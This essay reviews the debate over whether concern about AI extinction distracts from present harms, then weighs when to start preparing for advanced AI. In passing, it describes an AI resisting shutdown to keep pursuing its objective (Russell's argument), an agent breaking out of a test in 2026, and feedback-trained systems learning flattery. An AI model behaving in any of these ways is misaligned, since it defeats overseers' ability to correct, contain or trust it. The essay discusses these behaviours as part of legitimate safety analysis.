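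Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, found that demands for one of the two research communities to be quiet came overwhelmingly from people who work on present harms. He had expected both communities to accuse each other of taking attention away from their work. Häggström is a mathematician who says he sympathizes with the people who worry about extinction, so he may judge them leniently. But even Hinton, who thinks the threat from superintelligence is more serious, has said that bias and discrimination need urgent attention.

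Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set the distraction argument out formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype about AI and investment in it. It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for regulating themselves. It leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks. And it leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI.
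2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the simplest explanation is ChatGPT, which probably caused both the investment and the alarm. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. Discussion has also not been steered entirely towards the future. In 2024 Google's chief executive publicly called the biased output of his company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

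On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention is not always fixed, and that rules prompted by one kind of risk may help with another. They accept that some distraction could occur, and conclude only that the evidence for it is thin.

This is a good analysis of the argument's logic, but much of its evidence consists of single episodes from 2024, and some of them can be read the other way. Newsom's veto shows that the bill on catastrophic risk did not become law. It doesn't show that the bill cost nothing, since legislators had already spent time debating and passing it. A company could also talk freely about distant dangers in general while staying quiet about particular faults in its products. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

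Calling talk of extinction a "distraction" can mean that people who hear it come to care less about present harms, that institutions shift their agendas and money away from those harms, or that laws neglect them. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. For example, the public could care deeply about biased hiring software while the government spent its time on superintelligence.

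### What news of extinction does to people's concern

The claim about individuals has had the best test. In 2024 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, which they reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

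Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

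Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call *capability*. They realised this question might mix up two things, so the second experiment asked separately about *likelihood* (the chance of the outcome within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it occurred). The third experiment used all three measures.

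As one would expect, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise in the third experiment was 0.31, which could well be chance. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen at the same time. The effects of the existential headlines on those ratings were as follows.

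| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

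A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their *p*-values because they were testing many hypotheses, some of which would look true by luck. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the first effect in the table is clear. People who read about extinction became more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm, which goes against the distraction argument.

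The fall of 0.42 deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. It only just missed the standard, and people who think distant risks distract from present harms would expect it, since present harms may look smaller beside the end of the world. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. That experiment's estimate and unadjusted *p*-value of 0.45 imply a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as big as the earlier one is very unlikely among the Americans sampled. But there were no British participants, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible.

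Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Friedrich found something similar in an earlier experiment that Häggström describes, in which people who first read about existential risk gave more support to work on present harms.

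Reading five headlines in one sitting is not much like following months of news coverage. Participants could also rate every problem highly, whereas people with limited attention have to choose among problems. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank the risks and offered them a petition to sign, which would be closer to a real choice, but their published article concentrates on the ratings. The participants were also members of the public, so the experiment can't show what a minister puts on a summit's agenda, which grant a foundation turns down, or whether a newspaper has a reporter free to investigate a welfare algorithm. Hoes stated the result modestly in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

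Extinction may have been too weak a theme to distract many people from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most power to mobilise them. Existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who believe in the existential risk, so the result did not favour their cause. But they ran the test before the publicity around Coxon's resignation, and nobody seems to have repeated it since.

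### Agendas, money and laws

The early evidence on institutions comes from Grunewald, who works on AI governance and whose 2023 study both Häggström and Swoboda and colleagues cite. In the spring of 2023 the release of GPT-4 and two open letters had turned extinction into a news story. Grunewald looked for signs that work on present harms had suffered in the following months, and considered five kinds of evidence:

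- Policy: the Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The British summit a few days later leaned the other way, with three of its four roundtables on risk devoted to subjects connected with existential risk.
- Searches: Google searches for researchers and organisations concerned with present harms held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model, greater interest in existential risk went with less interest in copyright but more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.
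- Followers: prominent critics of present harms gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- Funding: the Ford and MacArthur foundations went on making grants to organisations in the field, and ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work.
- A parallel: rich countries took up climate change, a more distant danger, without obviously giving up on air pollution.

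Grunewald thought each of these pieces of evidence weak by itself, and they are still fairly weak together. ChatGPT had made people more interested in everything to do with AI, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they otherwise would have. Foundations also take months to change course. The evidence does count against the prediction of an immediate collapse.

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argue that the British summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, two efforts to set international rules for AI, gave priority to speculative catastrophes and so opened a "visibility gap" between what governments discuss and what AI does. To show what was missing, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories of damage to individuals, society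 and the natural world. The harms include discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright, and the unjust extraction of labour and natural resources.

Their review shows that scholars had not neglected present harms, since a substantial share of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. It does not measure governments' agendas, so the claim of a gap between those agendas and the research rests on their reading of the two processes. The roundtables in Britain partly support that reading. The organisers replied that an international meeting should take up dangers that cross borders, and that existing bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable, provided that the existing bodies do deal with those problems.

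In the American states, at least, governments have talked much more about present harms. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of all 18 state committees on AI that had published one. These committees study the technology and recommend policies to legislators or governors. Migineishvili and colleagues compared the risks in the reports with those in a catalogue of research papers on AI risk:

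| Risk | Share of research papers | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| AI that works unequally well for different groups | 17% | 50% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

None of the committees discussed extinction, the scenario said to be crowding out everything else. These are reports, not laws, and a mention can be a single sentence. Even so, it is hard to see how extinction could have distracted the committees.

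The same study suggests that enthusiasm for AI, and the companies that share it, may well have drawn more attention away from present harms than fear of AI has. In every sector the committees said more about AI's benefits than about its risks, and on agriculture they mentioned no risks at all. Of the 35 outsiders New Jersey's committee consulted, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues also note that the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies on the ground that they were barriers to innovation.

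Research on AI shows a similar pattern. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) examines which safety topics were covered between 2022 and 2025 in the technical documents of seven leading families of AI models and in papers at top AI conferences. False information and discrimination were the most covered throughout. In 2025, only about 10 of 18,000 papers dealt with harms to users' minds. Two of those concerned addiction to AI, and none concerned *deskilling*, the loss of abilities that people stop using. So some present harms are neglected. Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute this to the law, commercial incentives, the difficulty of measuring slow harms, researchers' preference for easy progress, and industry's influence over academic research. They don't list fear of extinction as a cause, though they admit that the list reflects their own judgment. They also did not count papers on loss of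 control, so their figures can't be used to compare attention to that subject with attention to present harms.

People who think concern about distant risks diverts money from present harms can point to some large sums. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute for work on existential risk. But the size of a gift doesn't show what the donor would otherwise have funded, and a donor who fears extinction might never have given anything to research on hiring software.

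The closest thing to a direct comparison concerns a different speculative subject, whether machines could have rights or moral status. Karthikeyan and Boudourides counted grants for research on this question and for research on biased AI. The two fields had produced similar numbers of papers, 9,694 on moral status and 8,769 on bias, but bias research had 0.43 grants per paper and moral status research had 0.14. Policy documents also drew on bias research about seven times as often per paper.

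The data show that funders and officials clearly favour work on bias, even if philosophers write as much about robots as others write about bias. This seems nearly the opposite of the "blind spot" that Karthikeyan and Boudourides infer, in which speculation about machines overshadows injustice to people. Work on extinction may attract quite different donors, so the comparison does not settle anything about it. It is still unclear whether money for catastrophic risk has come out of budgets for present harms, and finding out would require records of what funders turned down.

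### When two worries compete

Häggström offers a simple model in which work on existential risk and work on present harms draw on one pool of money. If the pool is fixed, more money for one means less for the other. But alarm about one may make people take the whole subject more seriously and so enlarge the pool, and some of the added money may go to the other.

A foundation might spend $10 million a year on AI's effects on society, with $8 million for present harms and $2 million for existential risk. Suppose it then decides to spend $3 million more on existential risk. If its total budget stays at $10 million, funding for present harms falls to $5 million. If alarm about existential risk also persuades its trustees to raise the total to $15 million, funding for present harms rises to $10 million. Funding for present harms grows whenever the total budget grows by more than the increase for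 existential risk.

Whether attention to distant risks takes resources from present harms depends on the resource and the period. Legislative sessions are short and trained staff are hard to find quickly, so both legislative time and staff are close to fixed in any one year, but a national research budget can grow over a decade. This is one reason people can look at the same events and disagree about whether distant risks are a distraction. A legislative aide sees one bill push another off the calendar, while a researcher sees the whole field expanding.

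Swoboda and colleagues mention removing bias and toxic language from a model's training data. On some views of existential risk, this would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. On those views, a company whose safety team has a free month must choose between that work and, say, studying whether the model would resist being shut down.

Some policies can address both present and future harms. A rule requiring companies to report serious failures would cover a chatbot that encouraged a user's suicide and also an agent that broke out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and the same office could investigate both. Independent testers with access to a model before its release can check it for discrimination and hacking skills in the same evaluation. A developer's legal liability for damage need not depend on which kind of harm occurred.

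Present harms can also build political support for reducing the larger risks. Trippenbach and colleagues think people worried about jobs and children will demand rules for AI in general, and that these rules would also reduce the larger risks. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also think work on current problems could help prevent extinction.

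The argument from human frailty, as Swoboda and colleagues call it, holds that AI can only threaten humanity through human failings such as haste, greed and poor judgment. On this view, people already have good reasons to correct those failings, so there is little need for separate work on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that one can't tell which failings matter most without studying how a catastrophe might happen. If every possible mistake counts as a human failing, the argument is true but useless, because it doesn't show what to correct. Shared rules can address much of the problem, but somebody still has to work out what the testers should look for.

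### Present harms that could contribute to a catastrophe

Some present harms from AI may also add to the distant risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's term *existential risk factor*, which means something that may not destroy humanity's prospects by itself but makes a catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, since it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

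Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI can act as such a factor in two main ways, without becoming generally intelligent. The first involves power. If governments believe they are in a race for AI, they may cooperate less, skip safety precautions and invest in autonomous weapons. AI also gives states new means to watch their citizens, and it has enriched companies that many governments struggle to regulate. The second involves information. A society divided by disinformation may be unable to agree on whether there is a pandemic, let alone how to respond to it.

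Marcetic's story of the Chinese ship fits this well. The chatbot made the kind of mistake that people meet every day. It became dangerous because it reached an armed force that was ready to act on it, in a confrontation between two nuclear powers. *Nature* similarly warned in 2023 that a race for military AI could end in a less discussed kind of doomsday.

The argument is attractive because it lets the two camps work on the same problems. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer it as a hypothesis, and they do not estimate how much any of these harms adds to the chance of catastrophe. It also supports work on some present harms more than others. Errors in military intelligence could plausibly lead to disaster in a few steps, while a program that unfairly rejects job applicants is very unlikely to. Ranking present harms by their contribution to existential risk would probably move money away from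 discrimination, which is among the best-documented harms and is the one that many people in the present-harms camp care about most.

The argument also relies on the expected-loss reading of proportionality, which some critics reject. A critic who rejects expected-loss reasoning about superintelligence because the probability is a guess would also have to reject it for disinformation, and justify work on disinformation by the damage disinformation does now.

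## The view that preparation must start early

People can measure a present harm and then act on it, but Russell thinks that waiting for a similar warning about AGI could leave too little time to respond. He gives the example of an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. He writes that it would set off a worldwide emergency project at once, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

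### How far the asteroid comparison holds

The example is persuasive partly because so much about the asteroid is settled. Astronomers could calculate its path and the year of the collision, and engineers know roughly how to prevent it, by pushing the asteroid off course. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Its development depends on what companies and governments decide, so it may speed up or stall, and could be deliberately delayed. Researchers also disagree about what would count as a solution. Ng's complaint that he knew of no productive work to do was about this lack of an agreed solution, a problem that is easy to miss in the asteroid example because the engineers have an obvious job.

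Russell's second comparison is stronger. Ng's remark about Mars suggests a project nobody would attempt, whereas companies already spend huge sums on making AI more capable. Russell thinks a fairer version would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. In this version, the danger comes from a project already under way, and the protection has to be ready before the project succeeds. Ng could accept that and still reply that engineers wait to design an air supply until they know something about the ship, rather than starting fifty years before anyone has built a rocket.

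Russell thinks researchers can start now, because he believes he knows which part of the design is wrong. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that nobody can specify such an objective completely and correctly, and that a highly capable machine would keep pursuing a faulty one. It would resist being switched off, even if it had no wish to live, because it can't reach its objective while it is off. He wants to rebuild the field on a different foundation. If he is right, preparation will take a long time, because it includes persuading a whole discipline to work differently.

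Preparing laws for AGI may take as long as developing it. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio responds to people who think AGI is decades away. He points out that nobody knows when it will arrive, and that legislation, regulators and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place. He adds that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including him, had expected its abilities to be decades off. AGI could therefore arrive without much notice, and it would be hard to speed up a treaty in response.

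### A model of lead time

Suppose a protection takes *m* years to prepare and the danger arrives *T* years from now, where *T* is uncertain. If work starts today, people will be unready if the danger arrives within *m* years. If they first wait *w* years, they will be unready if it arrives within *m* + *w* years. Waiting raises the chance of being unready from P(*T* ≤ *m*) to P(*T* ≤ *m* + *w*), so the price of waiting is

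P(*m* < *T* ≤ *m* + *w*),

the chance that the danger arrives in the years when an early start would have been finished and a late one would not.

Here is an invented forecast from someone who thinks the danger is probably more than 30 years away and may never come:

| Years from now | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the danger has arrived | 5% | 12% | 20% | 28% | 36% | 43% | 55% |

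If the protection takes 15 years, starting now leaves a 20 percent chance that it won't be ready in time. Starting in five years raises that chance to 28 percent, and starting in ten raises it to 36 percent. The ten-year delay adds 16 percentage points of risk, even though the forecaster believes the danger is decades off.

An asteroid behaves differently in this model. If it is due in exactly 50 years and deflecting it takes exactly 15, people can wait 35 years at no cost, and after that any further delay is fatal. With an uncertain date there are no free years. Each year of delay has a price from the beginning, though usually a small one. Uncertainty about the date therefore supports starting sooner, but it gives less support to the all-out emergency effort that Russell's example brings to mind. (Russell's own reason for haste is that the lead time is uncertain, and that fits the model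 too. If there were a 10 percent chance that deflection took between 40 and 50 years, waiting for ten of the 50 years would cost 10 points.)

A longer lead time doesn't always make an early start more valuable. If the protection took 200 years, it would probably come too late whenever people began. An unready world might also avoid catastrophe. If its chance of catastrophe were one in ten, the delay in the example would add 1.6 percentage points to the risk, rather than the 16 it would add if catastrophe were certain.

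The model's most doubtful assumption is that the work takes just as long whenever it starts. Suppose that ten years of general progress in AI would cut the preparation from 15 years to five. Then people who waited those ten years would finish in the same year as people who started at once, and would have done a third of the work. Waiting doesn't delay the finish as long as each year of it saves at least a year of preparation. It could easily save that much on a method for inspecting systems that nobody has designed yet, but it is hard to see why it would for a treaty.

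### Ord on the timing of work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. He found one general reason for working later and four for working sooner.

The reason to delay is *nearsightedness*. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to tackle it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the most important risk, that she had chosen the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she would have achieved more by working later.

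*Course setting* favours early work, because a movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes direction soon. So does *self-improvement*, which includes education, better organisation and political influence, because lasting gains are useful for longer if they come earlier. *Growth* means using labour now to get more later. Money invested at a few percent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought that an hour spent early on recruiting people to the cause could well yield a hundred hours of later work. The fourth effect, *serial depth*, applies to work whose stages must be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper, however many workers are available.

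Serial depth is the closest of these to Russell's argument about lead time and the one Ord was least certain of. The business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead, and he couldn't say how many years deep research would need or whether the head start was worth the risk of working on the wrong problem.

Ord roughly estimated that specific research done too soon could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thought labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much if it came early. If both figures have the same baseline, an hour of the best early work is worth more than a hundred hours of premature research. These figures are judgments rather than measurements, and Ord suggested that someone build quantitative models. He had helped to found the effective altruism movement,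 which depends on recruiting, so the conclusion suited what he was already doing. Growth is also a limited strategy, because recruits must at some point stop recruiting and solve the problem.

In 2015 Ng said that he saw no productive way to work on evil AI. Someone who accepted Ord's figures would have agreed that most technical work on it was premature, but not that nothing was worth doing. In *p* × *L* × *f*, the fraction *f* may be close to zero for one kind of work and quite large for another. Ord also allowed for some early technical research to find out whether the risk was credible, win the respect of academics and give a movement a concrete focus.

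He based the timing of his advice on a survey of experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most-cited researchers. Since that left 25 to 35 years, he recommended more groundwork "over the next decade" and more research on specific risks after that. That decade ended in 2024, so even someone who still accepts the 2014 forecasts should by now have moved much of the effort to the specific work that Ng thought unproductive.

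The practical gap between the two sides was once quite small. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Russell's *Human Compatible* ends its chapter on the debate with a joke that sceptics and believers hold the same position. Both want a couple of bright people to start on preliminary aspects of the problem, and neither wants to panic or ban AI research. That was in 2019, and some people on each side now want much more than that.

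### Has anyone prepared this early before?

Successful preparation for a strange and distant danger seems rare. In AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for cases in which people had tackled a severe, complex problem decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether their efforts were working. He checked 20 leads and found no clear example. He scored cases out of 10, giving the most weight to how early people acted and how little feedback they had. Leo Szilárd's efforts on nuclear weapons, used as a benchmark, scored 7.24. The highest-scoring new case, early action on antibiotic resistance, scored 7.11. The year 2000 computer problem scored 5.76, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering scored 5.70.

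Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each case, so his figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Finding no examples could also mean either that such efforts fail or that people rarely make them. His more useful finding is that feedback was available even where he had expected little. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina, for instance, could learn from earlier hurricanes. Feedback may be common enough that people working on AI risk will get it too, or AI may be an exception. Developers can now watch their AI systems misbehave, which favours the first possibility, provided that stronger systems go wrong in similar ways.

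Katja Grace, a researcher working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, studied how well Szilárd anticipated nuclear weapons. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. Szilárd correctly foresaw that a nuclear chain reaction would work, that bombs based on it could be thousands of times more powerful than any then in use, and that they might matter in the war with Germany. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon. It is unclear whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and Grace thinks it did neither.

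Szilárd later persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results. This worked until Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in France, declined to withhold a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. After he published it, several powers started weapons programmes. Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but it fell far behind for other reasons. His and Einstein's warning to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a government committee on uranium, but the committee does not seem to be why the American programme later sped up.

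MIRI had an interest in finding that early warnings work, but Grace's conclusions offer little support for that view. Szilárd was right about the danger and had years to act, yet he changed little. He struggled more with getting others to cooperate than with research, since a single refusal ended most of the secrecy. People who hope to slow AI by agreement face the same problem with many more participants.

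The Asilomar conference is the usual example of scientists acting responsibly in time. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, put off inserting DNA from a cancer-causing virus into a common gut bacterium after another scientist warned him it was dangerous. A method announced in 1973 made it easy to combine DNA in this way. Leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments in July 1974, and every laboratory complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, and drew up safety guidelines, which the main American funder of biology then adopted.

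The Asilomar conference fails as a precedent for work on distant risks, though. Grace (2015) concludes in *The Asilomar Conference* that the scientists dealt overwhelmingly with experiments they could already do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead, and little research had specifically prepared the scientists to respond. They went from first alarm to agreed rules in about three years, which is fairly good evidence for waiting until a danger takes shape.

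But the feared organisms hardly existed, so the rules never had to prevent a real catastrophe. Grace imagines that organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and that better procedures halve the rate. The procedures halve the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it would destroy civilisation, they only delay the disaster by a month. Partial preparation can therefore help a great deal against repeated small accidents but hardly at all against a single fatal one.

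The biologists also had earlier work to build on. Scientists had met to discuss the risks of tumour viruses a year and a half before, and most of the biologists had come across the growing literature on the ethics of genetic engineering. This looks like the general preparation that Ord recommends. The field was also small, and one funder paid for most of it. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary consensus harder to reach today, and Berg advises scientists to find common cause with the public before commercial interests arrive. Some remedies are therefore available only early on, which is a reason for haste that the lead-time model leaves out. In AI, commercial interests have already been present for years.

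**Asteroid detection** is the best case for preparing before anyone has found a threat. In 1994 fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left scars larger than the Earth. In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or some 20 percent of the total, according to the magazine Astronomy (2025). NASA was supposed to find 90 percent by 2008 and was close to that by 2009, according to the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). By 2013 it had found 95 percent.

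The search for smaller asteroids shows how long even a well-understood job can take. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of those over 140 metres by 2020 but, according to Astronomy, authorised no extra money. Physics Today's *NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress* (2013) reports that NASA had found only about 10 percent of these "city killers" and expected to miss the deadline by ten years at current budgets. Deflecting one would also take years. In this case, the lead time depended more on money than on any scientific problem.

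Astronomers could search without guessing which asteroid would be dangerous, and they could measure their progress. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* also describes the asteroid risk as quite well understood compared with other long-term risks. AI researchers have no comparable set of candidate dangers to work through. They can do something similar by testing each new model for dangerous abilities, but nobody can say what share of the possible failures the tests have found.

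### When nothing happens

The year 2000 problem (Y2K) shared most of the asteroid's convenient features. Older programs stored years as two digits, so they might mistake 2000 for 1900. Everyone knew the date, and the remedy was to check and rewrite the code. Americans spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem. Almost nothing went wrong on 1 January 2000, as one would expect whether the repairs had worked or most of them had been unnecessary.

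The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the spending was necessary, because evidence from 1998 and early 1999 had pointed to a real threat. The Australian economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K scare* (2004), judged most of it wasted. He points to Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and where nothing serious happened either. He also thinks people could have known this in time. A leading consultancy had predicted that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, as organisations moved into the 2000 financial year, and 55 percent during 2000. Reportedly, no critical system failed in 1999, so the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also about zero. Quiggin's alternative was to protect a few vital systems and fix the others if they failed.

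The committee offered several explanations for the calm abroad, including that other countries may have relied less on computers than Americans assumed, or may have done more repairs in the last two months than anyone noticed. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that suppliers sent software patches worldwide, protecting people who had done nothing themselves. Quiggin replies that if countries could safely copy American work at the last minute, Australia should have done so too.

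Both sides were defending earlier positions, since the senators had spent almost two years urging people to prepare and Quiggin had published sceptical articles before the date. Quiggin is probably right that much of the later spending achieved little, but the patches suggest that some of the earlier work protected nearly everyone. The committee itself reports that tests in late 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001 percent for chips built into equipment, compared with earlier projections of 2 to 3 percent. Those tests were worth doing, and more budgets should have changed in response.

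Quiggin also explains why such spending is hard to stop. A manager who proposed to wait risked blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if anything failed, while one who overspent could always say the repairs had prevented failures. Similarly, if AGI arrives and does no harm, people who worked on safety will say they prevented a disaster. There may be no country like Italy to compare with, because no one will be able to observe a world without the safety work.

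Two other lessons conflict. The first is about delay. Programmers had talked about the bug since the 1980s, but politicians took it up only in the late 1990s, when, Quiggin says, it was too late for a cheap full repair. Although Quiggin is a sceptic, he is making the same point as Russell. The second lesson is that fixing things after they fail was sensible for payroll software and would be for most faults in AI, provided somebody is still able to fix them.

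### What became of early AI safety research

By 2018 a small number of researchers had worked for some years on making advanced AI safe, so what followed tests part of Ord's claim about premature research. Learning from human feedback is the main success. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They trained one program to predict the answers and then trained the robot to score well by those predictions. With about 900 comparisons the robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but very hard to define in a formula. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and it helped turn a program that continues text into ChatGPT.

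This is evidence that people could do useful work on the problem in the years after Ng's remark. It is a weaker example of *distant* preparation, because the researchers were using the neural networks of their day and the method reached a mass product five years later. Companies might well have developed it anyway for commercial reasons, since roboticists had already trained machines on people's ratings. Ord thought this was one of the ways early work could be wasted.

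Critics have two complaints about the method. First, it trains a system to produce what people approve of, which includes flattery and confident mistakes they can't detect. This weakness should matter more as systems become more capable than the people judging them. Second, it made chatbots good enough to sell, which drew money and competitors into the race for AGI. The view that someone would have developed the method anyway weakens the second complaint, because it means the early researchers deserve less of the blame, as well as less of the credit.

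Russell's own programme has had less influence on products. His group at Berkeley proposed that a machine should treat its instructions as evidence of what a person wants, and should remain unsure about the rest. Slate Star Codex explains the idea with a robot told to make paperclips. If the robot thinks its owner probably wants one metal rod turned into paperclips but might want the whole world turned into them, it asks which. If the owner lunges for the off switch, the robot takes this as a sign that it has misunderstood, and lets itself be switched off.

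The hard part is deciding which wishes the robot should consider possible at the outset. In an example of Russell's, a person values paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot that never considered such a pattern could not learn it from any amount of evidence. But if the robot considered every conceivable pattern, it would learn nothing it could apply to the next day. Russell conceded that no working system solved this problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objects that a machine would have no reason to defer to people once it had learned all it could about their wishes. Developers of today's leading chatbots do not appear to train them this way, though many also want a model to work out what its user means.

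More abstract work has fared worse. Before 2018, MIRI's researchers concentrated on mathematical questions, such as how an ideal reasoner should make decisions or think about its own reasoning. Developers then made rapid progress with large neural networks, which they train instead of designing from principles, and have used little of that mathematics. In 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Some of the theory may still matter, but so far MIRI's early work looks like an example of the nearsightedness Ord described.

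Researchers who took up the subject before 2018 went on to lead safety teams at the largest companies, much as Ord's argument for growth would predict. Worry about AGI also helped create some of those companies, since the founders of OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021 said they wanted to develop powerful AI more safely than others would. To find out whether early recruiting returned ten times the effort put into it, one would have to subtract whatever those companies have added to the danger, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

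## How far off advanced AI now looks

When Ord gave his advice in 2014, he assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. Most people who wanted to wait expected it even later, or never. *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* excerpts an essay in which Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls the debate before ChatGPT. People with "short timelines" argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in 10 or 20 years, and that preparations could take just as long. People with "long timelines" replied that nothing suggested it would come in, say, the next 30 years, so everyone should concentrate on bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. One 2016 post used 8,500 words to argue that advanced AI had more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036.

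Toner thinks this was a sensible disagreement, but that the labels no longer mean what they did. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) summarizes her argument that many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. His example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. At the other end, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030.

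People with long timelines today often accept the same 20-year forecast that people once gave as their reason for starting work immediately. Someone can still argue for waiting, but calling 20 years a long time is no longer enough.

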